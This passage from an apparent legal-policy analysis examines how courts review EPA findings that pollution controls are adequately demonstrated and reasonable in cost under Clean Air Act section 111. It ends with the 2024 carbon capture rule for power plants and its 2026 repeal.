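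EPA had data on the catalytic system from coal-fired utility boilers but none from coal-fired industrial boilers. The challengers argued that the system was not adequately demonstrated for industrial boilers. The D.C. Circuit replied that a lack of data is unsurprising for a new technology and does not by itself invalidate a limit. EPA may reasonably extrapolate from a technology's performance in another industry, but it may not rely on "mere speculation or conjecture".

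The court accepted the extrapolation on these grounds:

1. Utility and industrial boilers are similar in design.
2. Combustion controls can bring both to similar levels of nitrogen oxides, so the catalytic system would have comparable amounts left to remove.
3. Industrial boilers have widely fluctuating loads, and the challengers said that the system would work less well on them for that reason. EPA had shown that it worked on utility boilers under a wide range of operating conditions, including some analogous to the load cycles of industrial boilers.

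The load cycles mattered most. The challengers had named a specific difference between the two settings, and EPA had evidence about that difference, though it came from the other industry. EPA had no such evidence about the recycle acid plants in *Essex*, and the same kind of inference failed there.

EPA also relied on how the control works to defend a single limit for all utility boilers, where it had previously set several. The catalytic system treats exhaust after combustion, so its performance depends much less on boiler design or fuel type than that of earlier controls, which acted inside the boiler. When challengers said that high-sulfur coal might be a problem, EPA cited continuous monitoring data from two American boilers burning such coal and similar evidence from boilers abroad. It had also considered whether alkaline metals in coal would poison the catalyst, and concluded that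 this was not a significant problem.

The evidence from two boilers was stronger than the evidence from two lime hydrators, which the court had found unpersuasive nineteen years earlier. EPA chose boilers that burned the coal its critics considered difficult, so their success suggested that boilers burning easier coal could also meet the limit. Nobody knew whether the hydrators were an easy case or a hard one. The court reasoned similarly that if a boiler burning only coal can meet the limit, so can one burning coal mixed with a cleaner fuel.

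EPA had no American data for lignite, a low-energy coal. The court let the agency combine results from American boilers burning high-sulfur coal with results from foreign boilers burning lignite, and said EPA did not have to test every type of coal from every location.

*Lignite Energy Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* is a good guide to the kind of comparison between industries that a court will accept, but is less helpful for predicting how similar the industries must be. The court stressed deference to EPA's scientific judgment and discussed the industrial boilers in only two paragraphs of a short, unsigned opinion. The judges in *National Lime* examined the data much more closely. An agency relying on such a comparison would be unwise to assume that its reviewing court will be as deferential as the one in *Lignite*.

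### From the present to a compliance date

The leading court decisions on forecasts concern cars, which EPA regulates under section 202 of the Clean Air Act. Section 202 is more favourable to forecasting than section 111 because its emission standards take effect only after the time EPA finds necessary "to permit the development and application of the requisite technology". Congress therefore expected some of the technology to be unfinished when EPA set a standard. Section 111 allows no such period for new plants. Courts still cite the car and factory cases together, because both require them to decide whether an agency had good reasons for a technical prediction.

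#### Who must prove that a forecast is reliable

In the 1970 amendments, Congress itself required at least a 90 percent cut in hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars, starting with 1975 models. It also let manufacturers apply for a one-year suspension if, among other things, they established that effective control technology was not available. International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler applied in spring 1972. EPA denied the applications in May, and the companies went to court.

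In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that EPA could consider only technology that existed when the companies applied. Manufacturers needed about two years to prepare for production, and their engineers admitted that they could keep improving the technology during that time. EPA could therefore rely on reasonable predictions about what technology would be available.

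The test results were bad for EPA. Car makers and equipment suppliers had reported on 500 test vehicles, and only one had met both the hydrocarbon limit of 0.41 grams per mile and the carbon monoxide limit of 3.4 grams per mile. The limits applied for 50,000 miles, and no car had been driven that far. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had told to study the question, had concluded that the technology was not yet available.

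EPA reached the opposite conclusion by adjusting the companies' figures. Its basic formula was:

*emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor*

The deterioration factor adjusts a car's predicted emissions for wear. For Ford's cars, EPA used average factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which meant that the cars would get cleaner as they aged. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.40 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, just inside the limit, EPA's factor would put it at 0.32 grams after 50,000 miles, while the Academy's would put it at 1.0 gram, more than twice the limit. EPA never explained why emissions would not get worse with age.

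Its other adjustments had similar weaknesses:

- General Motors had done little testing of the type of catalytic converter that EPA thought best. EPA took emissions from General Motors cars with no converter and estimated the effect of adding one from results obtained mainly on Fords.
- For Chrysler, EPA left out some high readings because it attributed them to faults elsewhere in the car. The court pointed out that cars on the road develop faults too.
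- EPA added 10 percent to the deterioration factor for the effect of lead in petrol, without saying where the figure came from.
- It assumed that drivers would pay for maintenance that kept emissions low.

EPA based its entire forecast on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car, and did not estimate the forecast's likely error. The Academy had estimated the margin of error in the manufacturers' data alone at plus or minus 20 to 30 percent.

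The D.C. Circuit divided the burden of proof according to who had the information. The companies controlled the test results, so they had to produce them and show that the technology was more likely than not unavailable, which they did. EPA had developed the forecasting method, so it had to present a reasoned case that the method was reliable before using it to override those results. EPA had not done this, so the court sent the decision back and gave the agency 60 days to reconsider it.

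The judges also considered what would happen if EPA was wrong. An EPA official had said at the hearings that the agency could correct a mistaken refusal to suspend the limits by relaxing them later, but could probably not correct a mistaken suspension. The court thought a late correction could do serious damage. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and cleaner cars were expected to drive worse and use more fuel. If Ford prepared its factories for the strict limits and EPA then relaxed them because a rival could not comply, Ford would be at a disadvantage. The extra pollution from a year's delay would be fairly small, since the limits for 1974 were already much stricter than before. After weighing these risks, the court held EPA's forecast to a higher standard.

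Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could assess the calculations. He wanted EPA to let the companies challenge its assumptions and question witnesses before it decided, so that informed opponents would find the errors. The majority reached its conclusion by examining the method for itself, though it also required some cross-examination when the case went back to EPA. The majority's approach depends on judges recognising a weak technical argument, which is easier when the agency hasn't explained a number than when its explanation is poor.

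#### What makes a forecast reasonable

Eight years later the court upheld a forecast about a device that did not yet work well enough. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), General Motors and other companies challenged a limit of 0.20 grams of soot and other particles per mile for diesel cars, starting with the 1985 model year. Diesel cars in 1979 emitted between 0.23 grams per mile (a Volkswagen Rabbit) and 0.84 grams per mile (an Oldsmobile).

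EPA expected manufacturers to comply mainly by fitting a trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches the particles and periodically burns them off. The device had to last 50,000 miles. The most durable one reported to EPA had lasted 12,800 miles, on a car that its testers drove without hard acceleration, hills or speeds above 45 miles an hour. It was still catching about 55 percent of the particles, as it had when new. EPA admitted that no design had yet been both efficient and durable enough. General Motors argued that nobody could say when a successful version would exist, and that any limit based on one was therefore premature.

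The D.C. Circuit held that EPA's forecast was reasonable if the agency answered any theoretical objections to the device, identified the major steps still needed to perfect it, and gave plausible reasons for believing that manufacturers could complete each step in time. EPA did not have to solve every engineering problem in advance or rebut speculation about unspecified difficulties.

EPA could support the theory with experiments in which burning off the particles had kept a filter efficient for more than 10,000 miles. It said the remaining steps were to find a durable filter material, choose a method of burning, and develop a control to start the burning automatically. General Motors agreed that these were the steps that needed more research.

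The durable filter was the hardest part, and EPA gave several reasons for expecting one by 1985. Many materials had filtered well at first, and most of the progress had come in the previous eighteen months. Few long tests had been run because researchers had put off paying for them until they had answered more basic questions, not because filters had repeatedly failed. The manufacturers themselves had mentioned 1985 as a possible date. EPA's timetable allowed two to two and a half years to finish the design and about the same time to prepare for production. The agency had originally proposed 1983, then decided that 1984 was more likely and added a year as a margin for error.

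The court also considered how the forecast might fail. If the finished device caught only 55 percent of the particles, most diesels would still comply, and EPA could accommodate the rest by loosening the limit slightly. If the filters wore out too soon, EPA would have to change the limit radically for all but the smallest cars. Poor durability was therefore a much more serious risk than low efficiency and deserved most of the scrutiny.

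The two car decisions are consistent, although EPA lost one and won the other. In 1972 EPA was trying to explain away a large body of unfavourable results shortly before production had to begin. In 1980 the results were few and mixed, production was years away, and EPA could still relax the limit without penalising a company that had already built cleaner cars. A longer lead time makes a forecast less certain, but it also gives engineers more time to meet the limit and the agency more time to correct it.

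EPA therefore had to provide less evidence for a filter that nobody had perfected than for baghouses already working at lime plants. The court explained that facts about existing plants can be collected, so an agency has no good reason to do without them, whereas no scientific method can calculate when engineers will solve a design problem. This reasoning is fair up to a point, but it could tempt an agency to present a weak claim about the present as a claim about the future.

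Section 111 offers some protection against this because the system must already have been demonstrated. The trap-oxidizer of 1980 would probably have failed that condition even under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading, because it had never worked reliably for nearly as long as a car lasts. In a section 111 case, the 1981 test is more useful for judging whether plants can meet a stricter limit in time with a system that already works. Opponents of EPA's carbon capture rules would say that even this use of the test goes too far.

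### A checklist for test results

A regulator that wants to base a limit on test results should be able to answer the questions below. One poor answer does not necessarily invalidate the limit. In *National Lime*, the D.C. Circuit sent the rule back because of its combined doubts, and said that no single objection would have been enough.

1. How did the testers choose their subjects, and what share of the suitable candidates did they test?
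2. What conditions could change the result, and how much of the normal range of each did the tests cover?
3. Did the tests include the worst conditions that operators should expect to meet repeatedly? If not, has the regulator counted the cost of avoiding those conditions?
4. Did the testers use the same workload, duration and method of measurement that will later determine compliance?
5. Could something other than the control explain the good results, as coarse dust might have done at the lime plants?
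6. Which results did the regulator leave out, and would it have had a reason to do so if they had been favourable?
7. How much does performance vary around its average, and is the average far enough inside the limit to allow for that?
8. If the results come from a different setting, what are the important differences, and what evidence is there about each?
9. Which figures did someone measure, and which did the regulator assume? Where a test could have checked an assumption, why did nobody run it?
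10. If the regulator is using a formula to predict performance, what shows that the formula is reliable, and how large might its error be?
11. If the control still needs work, what steps remain, and why should developers be able to finish each one before the deadline?
12. If the conclusion turns out to be wrong, who bears the cost, and can the regulator correct the limit without penalising those who complied early?

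## How courts judge the cost of a required control

A control that works may still cost too much for EPA to base an emission limit on it. Section 111 requires EPA to choose the best system "taking into account the cost", but sets no ceiling or formula. Congress did intend cost to matter, since in 1970 it rejected an amendment from Congressman Ryan of New York, who wanted industries to use the most advanced technology whether or not they found it economically feasible. The D.C. Circuit had to decide how closely to review EPA's judgment about cost.

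### The court's wording

Cement manufacturers argued in 1973 that EPA had to prepare a quantified cost-benefit analysis comparing the gain in air quality with the price of the equipment. The D.C. Circuit refused to require one, because Congress had given EPA only a few months to write each standard and because the gain was difficult, perhaps impossible, to quantify. EPA had to consider such an analysis if somebody submitted one, but did not have to produce its own.

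The court did include one economic question among those it sent back to EPA. The agency had to consider whether the dust limit "unduly precludes supply of cement", including supply of particular qualities, in particular areas or at low cost. The question arose because the evidence left it unclear whether wet-process plants, or any plant using an electrostatic precipitator, could meet the limit. In 1967 the country had 110 wet-process plants and 69 dry-process ones, and precipitators were cheaper than baghouses. If some plants cannot meet a limit, their customers may bear part of its cost.

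In *Essex*, the D.C. Circuit ruled out systems that are "exorbitantly costly in an economic or environmental way". The acid manufacturers wanted EPA to compare the costs and benefits of its 4.0-pound limit with those of the 6.5-pound limit they preferred. The judges again refused to require this. They found that EPA had considered cost reasonably, and said they had "no desire or special ability" to settle a dispute over the figures. Environmental costs had more effect. The court sent the limits for recycle acid plants and some coal-fired boilers back to EPA, both because of scrubber waste. For a typical high-sulfur coal, a lime scrubber would add about as much waste as the coal's ash.

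When the cement dispute returned to the D.C. Circuit in *Portland Cement Association v. Train* (1975), the manufacturers asked when economic considerations could justify a standard weaker than the strictest that technology allows. The court said it did not need to answer, but it reported two limits on cost that the EPA Administrator had described. An industry could not carry out a standard whose costs were "greater than the industry could bear and survive", however good the technology, and EPA would not require a control if there was a "gross disproportion" between its cost and the reduction it achieved. The court found no reason to disagree, and it did not have to apply either limit to a close case. It said the industry had not shown that it was unable to adjust "in a healthy economic fashion".

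In *Costle*, the Sierra Club argued that EPA could consider cost only when choosing a technology, and then had to set the strictest limit the technology could achieve. The D.C. Circuit replied that a technology's cost depends on how much pollution it must remove, so EPA can't calculate the cost without first deciding that amount. EPA must choose the achievable level that gives "the best balance of economic, environmental, and energy considerations", and it may count costs across the whole country and over many years. The judges suggested that a system that removes 95 percent of a pollutant but needs a lot of water might be best in the East, while one that removes only 80 percent might be best in the dry West.

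*Costle* is also a source of the words "excessive" and "unreasonable", but the court used them to describe EPA's conclusion that the cost of baghouses was neither. In *Lignite* (1999), the court returned to the language of *Essex* and said it would uphold EPA's choice unless the economic or environmental costs were exorbitant.

These phrases all leave EPA wide discretion, but they do not all set the same test. Whether an industry can "bear and survive" a cost depends on its finances, while "gross disproportion" depends on how much pollution the money removes. A rich industry could therefore survive paying for a control that removes almost no pollution, and a poor one might close rather than buy a control that removes a lot for its cost. "Best balance" differs from both because EPA has to strike it even among options that the industry can easily afford. "Exorbitant" and "excessive" both mean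 that a cost is too high, and the courts did not distinguish between them in these decisions.

Courts therefore apply one deferential standard of review to at least three questions: whether the industry can pay, whether the cost is in proportion to the reduction, and whether another option would be better overall. No court in these five decisions rejected a limit because it cost too much, so the decisions show that courts will accept high costs but do not establish a maximum.

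### Four measures of cost

EPA can express the cost of a control in several ways.

- Cost per ton removed is based on the control's yearly cost, which includes a share of the purchase price as well as running expenses. This measure is useful for comparing controls, but it does not show whether a plant's owner can pay.
- The share of capital cost shows how much more an investor must spend to build a plant. EPA estimated that air pollution equipment would make up about 12 percent of the investment in a new wet-process cement plant producing 2.5 million barrels a year. Running the equipment would account for 5 to 7 percent of the plant's operating costs.
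- The effect on product price matters most if customers can buy something else. A study for EPA concluded that cement makers could pass on the cost of controls because small price rises would not greatly reduce demand or drive builders to steel, asphalt or aluminium.
- Cost to the industry as a whole covers total spending, closures and lost supply. The same study expected some cement mills to close, but described them as obsolete in both cost and pollution.

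The D.C. Circuit relied on the study when it found that EPA had given some consideration to cost, and noted that the manufacturers had not challenged the study's findings. The court did not say what percentage would have been too high.

The measures can lead to different conclusions about the same control, as in this example with invented figures. A company plans a plant that would cost $200 million without the control and make a million tons of product a year, sold at $100 a ton. The control costs $50 million to install. The company counts a tenth of that as a yearly capital charge and spends $3 million a year running the control, for a total of $8 million a year. The control removes 20,000 tons of pollution a year. The industry has yearly revenues of $4 billion and expects to build five such plants.

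| Measure | Calculation (invented figures) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per ton removed | $8 million ÷ 20,000 tons | $400 |
| Share of capital cost | $50 million ÷ $250 million | 20% |
| Effect on product price | $8 million ÷ 1 million tons of product | $8 a ton, or 8% |
| Cost to the industry | 5 × $8 million ÷ $4 billion | 1% of revenue |

The control looks cheap if regulators have accepted controls costing $1,000 a ton elsewhere. It also looks cheap for the industry as a whole. But an investor would see the price of the plant rise by 25 percent. Whether customers will pay 8 percent more depends on their alternatives. If a rival material costs the equivalent of $103 a ton, the company may never build the plant.

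The cost per ton also depends on how much the plant runs. Suppose it operates only a quarter as much, and running expenses and pollution fall in proportion. The capital charge stays at $5 million, so the yearly cost is $5.75 million for 5,000 tons removed, or $1,150 a ton. This is one reason a regulator might require an expensive control only at heavily used plants, as EPA did with catalytic reduction for turbines.

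In *Costle*, comparing capital spending alone would have made the cheaper rule look more expensive. EPA's computer model compared the sliding-scale sulfur dioxide limit with a uniform requirement to remove 90 percent. The model predicted that utilities would build more new plants under the sliding scale, so capital spending by 1995 would be $6 billion higher than under the uniform rule. But the sliding scale would cost $3.6 billion a year more than the old limits, compared with $4.1 billion for the uniform rule. Both would cut emissions by 3.1 million tons, so each ton removed would cost $1,161 under the sliding scale and $1,323 under the uniform rule.

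An average cost can also obscure the high cost of the last reductions. When EPA changed the model's assumptions about oil prices and nuclear power, the uniform rule cut emissions by 100,000 tons more than the sliding scale and cost $1.8 billion more, or $18,000 for each additional ton. The D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's decision to keep the sliding scale.

### Weighing costs against benefits

A cost-benefit analysis weighs all of a rule's benefits to the public against all of its costs, usually in money. The inquiry under section 111 is narrower and can lead to the opposite result. In the invented example, suppose each ton of pollution does $100 of harm. The control then prevents $2 million of harm a year at a cost of $8 million and fails a cost-benefit analysis, even though $400 a ton is less than regulators accept elsewhere. If each ton does $1,000 of harm, the control prevents $20 million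 of harm a year and passes, but its cost could still be more than the industry can bear if customers refuse to pay the higher price.

The section 111 inquiry involves some weighing. "Gross disproportion" is a rough comparison of cost with results, and *Essex* required EPA to compare the sulfur dioxide a scrubber removes with the waste it creates. EPA can make both comparisons without putting a price on illness or dirty air.

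The Supreme Court's decision in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) is the main authority for going further. Section 112 required EPA to decide whether it was "appropriate and necessary" to regulate hazardous pollutants from power stations, and EPA had decided this without considering cost. The Court held that EPA had to consider cost, as the agency acknowledged in its 2015 memorandum, but did not require a formal analysis that expressed every benefit in dollars.

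There is a reasonable argument for applying *Michigan* to section 111. The word "best" is about as open as "appropriate", and it is hard to call a system the best if it costs far more than its benefits are worth. In a 2011 case about carbon dioxide from power stations, which the memorandum quotes, the Supreme Court said that deciding how much to regulate requires an "informed assessment of competing interests". The D.C. Circuit's reasons for not requiring a cost-benefit analysis have also weakened. In 1973 EPA had 120 days to propose a standard and 90 more to adopt it, but it now has a year for each step. The Administrator also qualified his claim that comparing costs with benefits was a practical impossibility, adding "at least at this time".

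The arguments against using *Michigan* to require a full cost-benefit analysis under section 111 are stronger than the arguments for it. Section 111 already requires EPA to consider cost, so it does not have the gap that the Court filled in *Michigan*. That case concerned whether to regulate at all, while the cost clause in section 111 applies when EPA decides how strict a limit should be. The Court also stressed that the Act treats power plants differently from other sources of hazardous pollutants. When Congress amended section 111 in 1977, it told EPA to consider energy needs and environmental side effects as well as cost. It did not add a cost-benefit test, although the D.C. Circuit says Congress knew of the earlier decisions.

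*Michigan* therefore makes it risky for EPA to ignore evidence that a rule's costs far exceed its benefits. The "gross disproportion" limit already suggested this risk. Neither requires EPA to put a money value on every benefit, though the Supreme Court could interpret section 111 more strictly than the D.C. Circuit has.

### Who must produce the figures

EPA must estimate the cost of a control first, since it cannot take cost into account otherwise. The Act also requires EPA to prepare an economic impact assessment covering inflation, competition, consumer costs and energy use before it issues a standard. Companies that dispute the estimate must object during the rulemaking and supply their own evidence. In *Train*, the manufacturers complained that EPA treated cement more harshly than asphalt, a competing product. Such a comparison is relevant to cost, but the manufacturers had never raised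 this one with EPA. They had submitted a cost-benefit study, which the D.C. Circuit said EPA had "rationally rejected".

In *Train*, once EPA had considered cost, the manufacturers had to show that they could not adjust. That is a heavier burden than industry faced in *National Lime*, where EPA had to show that its test results represented the industry even though the manufacturers had sent no data. The difference makes practical sense because companies know their own finances better than EPA does, just as AI developers would know their oversight costs better than a regulator would, though it also gives them a chance to exaggerate those costs.

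Courts look more closely at disputed forecasts, as *Costle* shows. The Sierra Club attacked EPA's computer model for its "perverse hypothesis" that weaker controls could mean less pollution. EPA explained that utilities try to minimise costs, so they tend to keep old, dirtier plants running when new ones require expensive controls. The Institute for Policy Integrity describes the same incentive in its 2024 brief. The D.C. Circuit warned that such models are imperfect and open to manipulation, and that small changes in assumptions can drastically alter the results. It still allowed EPA to rely on the model because the agency had published its assumptions, admitted the uncertainties, answered objections and rerun the model with assumptions the Sierra Club preferred.

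The utilities used actual bills to challenge EPA's cost estimates for baghouses. Replacing filter bags in the first year had cost about $250,000 at one 350-megawatt unit and $321,000 at each of two 305-megawatt units, which the utilities said was more than EPA had allowed. EPA had published estimates only for units of 200, 500 and 1,000 megawatts, so the judges estimated the figures for sizes in between. They found that EPA had allowed $440,000 for a 350-megawatt unit and $390,000 for a 305-megawatt unit, more than the utilities had spent.

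The utilities also said the bags would resist the flow of gas more than EPA expected and so cost more to run. EPA calculated that this would add $191,000 a year, or 4.5 percent of the baghouse's annual cost and less than 1 percent of the utility's operating costs. It concluded that the increase was not excessive. The court called that conclusion "a judgment call with which we are not inclined to quarrel".

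## Carbon capture at power plants: found demonstrated in 2024, found not demonstrated in 2026

In May 2024, EPA published limits for coal- and gas-fired power plants after finding that capturing 90 percent of a plant's carbon dioxide was adequately demonstrated and reasonable in cost. In September 2026, it repealed most of those limits after finding that this level of capture was neither adequately demonstrated nor reasonable in cost. Congress had not changed section 111 in between, but a new administration had taken over the agency.

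Carbon capture and storage (CCS) has three parts. Equipment at the plant separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust, usually by passing the exhaust through a liquid that absorbs the carbon dioxide and then heating the liquid to release it. A pipeline carries the compressed carbon dioxide away, and an operator injects it deep underground. If any of the three parts fails, the plant must either stop generating or release its carbon dioxide into the air.

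A "90 percent" capture rate can mean several things. A unit that removes 90 percent of the carbon dioxide from the gas it treats, but treats only three-quarters of the plant's exhaust, captures 67.5 percent of the plant's carbon dioxide while it is running. If the unit is also out of service for a tenth of the time that the plant burns coal, the annual rate falls to about 61 percent. Supporters and opponents of a limit can therefore quote very different rates for the same project and both be correct.

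### Partial capture in 2015

EPA issued carbon dioxide standards for new coal and gas plants on 23 October 2015, according to the fact sheet it published when it first proposed to repeal them (EPA, 2025). It based the limit for new coal plants on partial capture, so an owner could comply with a unit that treated only part of the exhaust and captured less carbon dioxide than a 90 percent system would.

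The 2026 repeal left the 2015 limit in force. That limit is based on partial capture, while EPA maintains that 90 percent capture is not adequately demonstrated. These positions are compatible because a system can be demonstrated at one level of performance but not at a higher one.

EPA now proposes to repeal the 2015 limit too, because it says it has no authority to regulate these emissions. EPA (2026) estimates that removing all the remaining carbon dioxide standards for power plants would save $370 million in compliance costs over twenty years, while the repeal it has already completed would save up to $310 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the larger one includes wider effects such as cheaper electricity. Still, the gap suggests that the remaining standards require little of the plants that companies are likely to build.

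### *West Virginia v. EPA* and the return to plant equipment

In 2019 the first Trump administration replaced the Clean Power Plan, which relied on generation shifting, with the Affordable Clean Energy rule. The new rule interpreted section 111 as covering only measures that an owner can apply "at or to" an individual plant (National Law Review, 2026). It required modest improvements in how efficiently plants turn heat into electricity (Mondaq, *Power Plants See Fewer Emissions Regulations As EPA Repeals Greenhouse Gas Limits*). The D.C. Circuit rejected this interpretation of section 111 in 2021, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court.

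In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected generation shifting under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming power over a matter of great economic and political significance to show clear authorisation from Congress. The Court held that the words "best system of emission reduction" were not clear enough to let EPA decide how much of the country's electricity should come from coal. It did not decide whether any particular equipment was adequately demonstrated.

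After the decision, EPA needed controls that work at the plant itself. Efficiency improvements qualified but cut carbon dioxide only slightly. Carbon capture also qualified, since the equipment cleans the exhaust of the plant that installs it, and it could cut emissions far more. Much of the 2024 rule therefore depended on whether capture was ready.

### The 2024 finding

The 2024 rule, known as the Carbon Pollution Standards, divided plants by type and by how long their owners meant to run them:

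- Existing coal plants with a long future ahead of them had to meet a limit based on 90 percent capture by 1 January 2032.
- Existing coal plants that their owners expected to keep for a medium term had to meet a limit based on burning 40 percent natural gas alongside the coal, by 1 January 2030. Engineers call this co-firing.
- Coal plants undergoing a large modification had to meet a limit based on 90 percent capture.
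- New gas turbines supplying steady, "base load" power had to meet an efficiency standard from start-up, and a limit based on 90 percent capture from 2032.

EPA projected that the rule would cut carbon dioxide from the power sector to 75 percent below its 2005 peak and prevent 1,200 premature deaths in 2035 alone, according to KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants*. The agency also expected $120 billion in health benefits through 2047.

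The dispute over whether capture works centres on a few projects, including Boundary Dam, the Canadian coal plant whose record the attorneys general supporting repeal had criticised, and Petra Nova, which is attached to the W.A. Parish coal plant in Texas. Petra Nova's builder, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had first tried the process on a smaller scale at Plant Barry in Alabama, according to an appendix to comments on the repeal by the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports carbon capture (CATF 2025). Petra Nova treated only part of the plant's exhaust, a side stream equivalent to the output of a 240-megawatt generator.

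Petra Nova ran from January 2017 to September 2020 and captured 83 percent of the carbon dioxide its owners had planned to capture. The figure rose from 72 percent in 2017 to 95 percent in 2019 as engineers fixed technical problems, many of them similar to those at Boundary Dam. The capture unit caused 28 percent of the project's unplanned outages. The project's income depended on enhanced oil recovery, which injects carbon dioxide into an old oilfield to push out more oil, so the owners suspended the project when oil prices fell. They later restarted it.

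These figures support EPA's 2024 finding, though less directly than they may appear to. The 83 percent is a share of a planned volume, so it reflects both how well the equipment worked and how often it ran, and it cannot be compared with a limit based on 90 percent removal. The steady improvement is more useful evidence because it suggests that the early trouble came from faults engineers could find and correct. Most outages began outside the capture unit, and their effect on emissions depends on what failed. A coal boiler that breaks down stops emitting, so the idle capture unit does no harm. But if the pipeline or the capture unit's steam supply fails, the boiler may keep burning coal and release its carbon dioxide.

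The 2020 suspension is evidence about cost more than reliability. The equipment was working better than ever when the owners turned it off because oil was cheap. Their decision showed that the equipment did not pay for itself and that its finances depended on a market many other plants could not use.

#### Who pays for the capture

Federal tax credits for storing carbon dioxide make the cost of capture hard to state as one number. If capture costs $100 a ton and the credit pays $80, the plant's owner bears $20 and taxpayers bear $80, but society as a whole still spends $100. A regulator would look at the $20 to decide whether the industry can bear the cost, but would have more reason to look at the $100 to decide whether the cost is in proportion to the emissions reduction. Section 111 requires EPA to take cost into account but does not specify whose cost.

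In 2024 EPA found the cost of carbon capture reasonable after taking into account the tax credits available to plant owners. In 2026 it counted those credits as a cost to taxpayers, saying that Americans would save billions of dollars by not having to fund them. A credit moves money from taxpayers to plant owners, so if EPA counts the taxpayers' saving when it repeals a rule, it should also count the owners' loss. Otherwise its analysis will overstate the gain from repeal.

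#### The deadline

The 2024 rule appeared in the Federal Register on 9 May 2024, which gave owners of existing coal plants a little over seven and a half years before the 2032 deadline. In the D.C. Circuit's cases, a long lead time can support a forecast that a technology will improve. In joint comments defending the rule, CATF and NRDC (2025) argue that EPA needed no such forecast because it had correctly found 90 percent capture to be demonstrated already. (NRDC, the Natural Resources Defense Council, brought one of the challenges in the 1981 diesel case.) In their view, the years before 2032 were for designing, financing and building a known system. If that is right, the objection that section 111 forbids EPA to rely on future inventions does not apply. But if the existing projects fall short of 90 percent, the rule did depend on the technology improving.

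Opponents asked EPA to reconsider, and the agency denied or partly denied their petitions in a notice published on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration (Federal Register, 2025).

### The reversal

EPA announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and in June it published a main proposal and a narrower alternative. The main proposal would have repealed every greenhouse gas standard for power plants. EPA (2025) explained that, under the main proposal, the agency could regulate these plants only if it found that their carbon dioxide contributes significantly to dangerous air pollution, and that it would find it does not. The alternative would have removed only the standards based on 90 percent capture and the guidelines for existing coal-, gas- and oil-fired steam plants.

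EPA adopted the alternative. Administrator Lee Zeldin signed the rule on 14 September 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register three days later. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), EPA found that 90 percent capture at long-term coal plants has not been adequately demonstrated, that its costs are unreasonable, and that plants cannot achieve the resulting limit by 1 January 2032. EPA used similar reasoning for modified coal plants and new turbines.

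If a court upheld any one of these findings, that alone would defeat the limit, so the repeal is harder to overturn than one based only on demonstration. For example, a court might conclude that Boundary Dam and Petra Nova do demonstrate the equipment but still accept EPA's view that companies could not build enough pipelines in time.

| Contested point | EPA in 2024 | EPA in 2026 | What the disagreement depends on |
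|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale operation | Existing projects gave enough evidence for a national limit | The technology is not available at the scale and pace the rule required | Whether a unit treating part of a plant's exhaust can stand for one treating all of it |
| Sustained or peak capture | Plants could meet a limit based on 90 percent | 90 percent is undemonstrated and plants could not meet the limit by 2032 | Whether to judge a project by its best days or by its record over years |
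| Combining separately proven parts | Capture, transport and storage together formed a demonstrated system | 90 percent CCS does not qualify as a demonstrated system | How much success with each part proves about the whole |
| Pipelines | Owners had time to obtain them | They are unlikely to be ready by 1 January 2032 | How quickly companies can get permits and build |
| Cost | Reasonable | Unreasonable | Whether to count the cost to owners, to taxpayers or to both |

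The rule also removed two requirements for reasons that had little to do with carbon capture. The first was co-firing, which would have required coal plants to burn 40 percent gas. EPA decided that co-firing wastes natural gas, that the necessary pipelines would probably not be available by 2030, and that the requirement is a form of generation shifting, which *West Virginia* forbids. The second covered gas- and oil-fired steam plants. According to the National Law Review, EPA reasoned that once the coal requirements were gone, state plans covering only these plants would use up resources for little or no further reduction in emissions. This may be the weakest part of the repeal, since EPA did not find that the controls for these plants had failed any of the statutory tests.

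### Testing the two findings against the record

The case against the 2024 finding is strongest on sustained performance. The highest longer-term capture rate that the attorneys general reported for Boundary Dam was 63 percent. At that rate, a plant releases 37 percent of its carbon dioxide, almost four times the 10 percent it would release if it captured 90 percent. That shortfall is far larger than the one the D.C. Circuit tolerated in *Essex*. A defender of the finding could reply that no rule required Boundary Dam to capture 90 percent, so its yearly figures partly reflect its owner's choices. That is a fair point about motive, but the evidence still lacks years of operation at 90 percent.

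States supporting repeal said in an August 2025 letter that capture had not "yet" been adequately demonstrated and that its cost was unreasonable, and warned that co-firing would harm the national grid (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued more specifically that 90 percent capture was not demonstrated "at scale". Neither phrase appears in section 111. *Essex* requires a system to be reasonably reliable and efficient, so the scale of existing projects matters only if larger units would behave differently. A 240-megawatt side stream is already an industrial installation. The attorneys general raised a harder problem about Boundary Dam, which is that projects treating a steadier partial stream provide less evidence of how capture performs when a plant's output rises and falls.

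The California Attorney General and other states opposed repeal, arguing in their comments that the systems behind the 2024 rule are adequately demonstrated and reasonable in cost, and that plants can achieve the limits. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law and a group of experts called EPA's opposite finding erroneous. CATF and NRDC added that the proposal had not questioned whether the transport or storage of carbon dioxide was demonstrated. If so, the technical dispute is limited to the capture unit. How fast companies could build pipelines is a separate question, because a particular plant might not have access to one in 2032 even though the technology is proven.

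That distinction also matters for the argument of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supported repeal. It noted that access to pipelines was limited and that carbon capture had grown little even in places that had them, and concluded that EPA had probably overestimated how economic the technology was. Slow growth is weak evidence that capture does not work, because a power company has little commercial reason to clean its exhaust unless the law requires it. It is better evidence about cost, because tax credits were already paying companies to store carbon dioxide. If few companies took up the offer, the credits probably did not cover the cost of capture.

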